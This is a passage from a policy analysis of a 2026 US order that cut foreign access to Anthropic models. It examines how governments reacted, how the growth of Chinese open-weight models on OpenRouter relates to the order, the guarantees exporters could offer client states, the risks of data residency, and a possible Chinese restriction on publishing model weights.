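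AI models are easier to replace than networks such as payment systems. A bank that leaves the main payment network can no longer reach the banks that stay, whereas a model answers a question equally well whether it has one user or a billion. A ministry can therefore switch models even if no one else does. Chips and large cloud services are harder to replace because only a few companies can afford to build the factories and data centres. The argument that exporters drive clients away each time they cut off access is therefore strongest for models and weakest for the hardware they run on.

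### What governments said and did after the June order

The best-known reactions came from people who were not in government. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president in 2027, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to IAPP. The British complaint about interrupted research and tests came from Al Carns, a former minister. In Canada, Aidan Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells an alternative to American models, so he stood to gain if Canadians agreed.

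The main policies that commentators linked to the order were already under way. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, earlier in June. The package needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Canada's national AI strategy promises to build alliances with like-minded countries so that Canadians "have choices in the AI tools they use". Canada published it in the same week as the order, but the order came on a Friday evening, so the strategy can't have been a response to it.

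Much of the public money is older still:

- Canada's 2024 budget set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars for computing power.
- Britain announced up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025.
- The European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025.
- The Dutch government committed €13.5 million in 2023 to GPT-NL, a language model trained in the Netherlands.

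Client states' AI funding varies more than their rhetoric. The Dutch grant could pay for a final training run like Kimi K2's, but not for a competitor to Fable 5. France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, but most of it was private money, and some of the largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment company. French courts have jurisdiction over data centre buildings in France, but foreign ownership and American chips give other governments influence over what happens inside them.

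The lower house of the Dutch parliament had already passed several motions in March 2025 asking the government to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies. The motions expressed the house's wishes but did not themselves move any data.

Dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations had also begun moving away from large American technology companies, or were planning to, because they feared a "kill switch", according to a Wired article cited by IAPP. The June order strengthened their case for leaving, but it is much harder to show that it led to a budget or law that would not otherwise have existed.

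Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that in late June the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its effort to build an American-led bloc for AI and chip supplies. The article lists erratic export controls among the obstacles to selling American AI abroad.

### Use of Chinese open-weight models since June

If the June order had driven clients away, the use of open-weight models should have risen faster afterwards. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, an American company that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Open-weight models processed 31 per cent of the tokens on its platform in the week of December 1, 2025, and 78 per cent in the week of November 23, 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Seven of the ten largest developers of these models were Chinese and together accounted for 83 per cent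 of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study.

This looks like an exodus, but it started too early for the order to have caused it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* reports that the week ending November 22 was the thirtieth in a row in which Chinese models led the platform. The first of those weeks ended around May 3, nearly six weeks before Lutnick's letter. Other measures changed even earlier:

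- Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones, as Lambert and Brand found.
- Among the leading open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens had reached about 73 per cent by January 2026.
- *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, found that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2 per cent of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of the following year.

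Price explains much of the growth. Agents sent 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. They reread the same files and instructions at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person. At that volume, small differences in token price add up to large differences in cost. The average price of a token on the platform fell by 84 per cent between January and November, and OpenRouter attributes 28 per cent of that fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models.

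Customers still pay for closed models when the work is valuable. Closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, although they handled less than a quarter of the tokens in late November. If both figures describe the same period:

(75 ÷ 22) ÷ (25 ÷ 78) ≈ 11

The average token from a closed model cost about eleven times as much as the average token from an open one. Few customers would pay that if they saw the open models as full substitutes.

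OpenRouter's figures also cannot show why a customer chose a model, or whether the customer was a government. They exclude the developers' own services, the large clouds and, most importantly here, machines that clients run themselves. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on a closed network never appears in them, and Lambert and Brand point out that even a large deployment may count as a single download. Automated programs that repeatedly fetch the same small model also inflate download totals. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which could not replace a frontier model.

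A customer that uses Chinese weights is not necessarily independent. If it reaches DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, it depends on an American intermediary and on whichever company runs the servers. It can change hosts easily because 131 companies now supply models through the platform, but the US government could direct many of them.

Scientists have moved in the same direction as programmers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of this year's research papers built on a single model family used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of that use. Researchers have their own reasons to choose open models, since they often need to inspect a model or keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat their work.

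On this evidence, the June order probably strengthened a movement that low prices and better open models had already started. This is a problem for an exporter relying on the third premise, because a client that adopted open weights to save money is just as hard to cut off as one that did so out of fear.

### Offering clients guarantees

An exporter that wants to keep foreign customers can try to make them less afraid of depending on it. The Trump administration has tried to do this by redefining AI sovereignty. In a statement quoted by CNAS, it argues that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best in class technology". The argument has some merit, since a ministry defending its networks may be safer with an excellent model that a friendly government could withdraw than with a mediocre one that nobody could take away.

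A client state can own American chips, but the leading American developers do not sell readable copies of their best models. A client that rents Fable 5 through an API is using one of those models without owning it.

CNAS calls the redefinition clever but inadequate, because foreign governments want to set their own terms, which differ widely. Honduras speaks of national ownership and control of its data. Britain's AI minister has described sovereignty as the state's strategic leverage to secure access to AI and its benefits. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, a definition no American export could satisfy.

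For the others, the think tank proposes that the American AI Exports Program make four commitments:

- Security: offer confidential computing for sensitive work, and help pay for it where the extra cost would put buyers off.
- Resilience: keep services running through fires, attacks and other crises, with backups in more than one country.
- Openness: include American open-weight models that have passed strict safety tests.
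- Partnership: give local companies a real part in the work. In Honduras, the Californian company MeetKai supplied its system through the state telephone company, Hondutel.

These measures would address several of the clients' complaints, but none would commit Washington not to order a cut-off. Backups in three countries don't help if one company runs them all and is ordered to stop service.

Open models come closest to guaranteeing a client continued access, since it can keep published weights whatever happens later. CNAS acknowledges that this creates a dilemma for the United States, because open models also weaken commercial control and safeguards. It proposes offering the strongest closed models to trusted countries and open ones to countries that insist on them. Hedlin also supports American open models but warns that users can often remove their safeguards easily, so a model that passed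 its tests before release may not stay safe. Daniels and Dohmen accept more of that risk in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026). They recommend stronger support for open models, adjusted export controls and incentives for permissive licences to counter China's influence. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, adds that open-source software already runs much of the internet and parts of the US military.

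A government could also promise notice before a cutoff. If Washington guaranteed eleven weeks of continued service after any order, the ministry in the example could replace its model without serious harm. This concedes less than a promise never to cut anyone off, so it may be more believable. But it would rule out orders like the one Lutnick issued in June, which was meant to take effect the same evening. An administration that thinks a model is dangerous is unlikely to leave it running for eleven weeks, and one that makes the promise in good faith cannot easily bind the next. The European Union's digital chief returned from Washington without even a general assurance.

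Some clients will therefore prefer a guarantee of access to the model's weights. A provider could deposit the weights with a third party that would release them to the client if service ended. The arrangement's reliability would depend on where the third party was, since the exporting state could forbid a company under its jurisdiction to release them.

### What independence costs

Keeping data at home exposes a client state to other dangers. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates in 2026 disabled two of Amazon Web Services' three data centres there and caused severe failures in banking, payments and business services. Amazon normally lets customers keep backups in other countries, but the Emirates' data-residency rules, which require some data to stay in the country, limited customers' use of this option.

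The rules protected the data from foreign courts and companies but left it within range of Iranian weapons. All the data centres in one country can be in danger at once, especially if the country is small, so using three sites there may be little safer than using one.

CNAS concludes that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis rather than control over a location. That definition would benefit American cloud companies, which have data centres in more countries than any local rival. In CNAS's other, weaker example, a fire in March 2021 destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French company OVH, along with the data of thousands of customers who had no copy elsewhere. Those customers could have kept a second copy in another French city, so the fire shows the danger of having no backup, not the danger of keeping data in one country.

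A state can also store data abroad without giving up legal control of it. Since the late 2010s Estonia has kept copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. A Gulf state could seek a similar agreement with a country outside missile range, though it would then depend on that country and on the cables between them.

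Open weights remove part of this problem because they are already public, so a ministry can leave copies in five countries without revealing anything. It still has to protect its own reports, its fine-tuned version and its records of past work. It also needs working chips at a second site, which would cost about another $1.3 million, and staff who know how to start the model there. Until it buys this second set of machines, the ministry is protected against action by Washington but not against a fire at the first site.

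### If China stopped publishing weights

Clients that use Chinese models to escape American control have to consider what Beijing might do next. China's draft export controls would give companies an automatic licence to publish a restricted model, so in their present form they would not stop open models from leaving China. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* nevertheless describes them as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the draft signals that Beijing could stop the releases later, which would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

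Chinese officials had discussed harsher measures before. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says the government could certainly stop publication, by law or by other means. It had not done so by late October, when the draft was open for comment and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 was available to download (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

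Beijing has good reasons to keep letting developers publish open weights. Cheung and Wang describe them as a way to make up for China's shortage of computing power and to give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. But they expect Beijing to keep sensitive models at home, and those would probably include the ones a ministry abroad would most want for defending its networks.

A ban would not affect existing copies. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A downloaded model runs without its developer's permission, and thousands of people outside China could replace a lost copy. The ministry could keep running and fine-tuning Kimi K3 as long as it had chips.

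The model would become outdated, however. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, nobody took their place, and closed models kept improving at the same pace, a client whose model was four to seven months behind on hacking would be sixteen to nineteen months behind a year later. It would have that year to find another supplier, far longer than the thirteen weeks the ministry needs.

American developers might fill the gap left by a Chinese ban. Lambert and Brand found that two large American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of their size. A ban could therefore send clients back to American companies, which gives Beijing another reason to hesitate.

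Clients would be worse off if Chinese companies replaced downloads with hosted services. The draft exempts API access, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. If Beijing later made publication harder and kept that exemption, a client that wanted the newest Chinese model would have to send its requests to servers in China or to a Chinese company's cloud. It would then be in the same position as many of Anthropic's customers on June 12, except that Beijing would be the government able to give the order.
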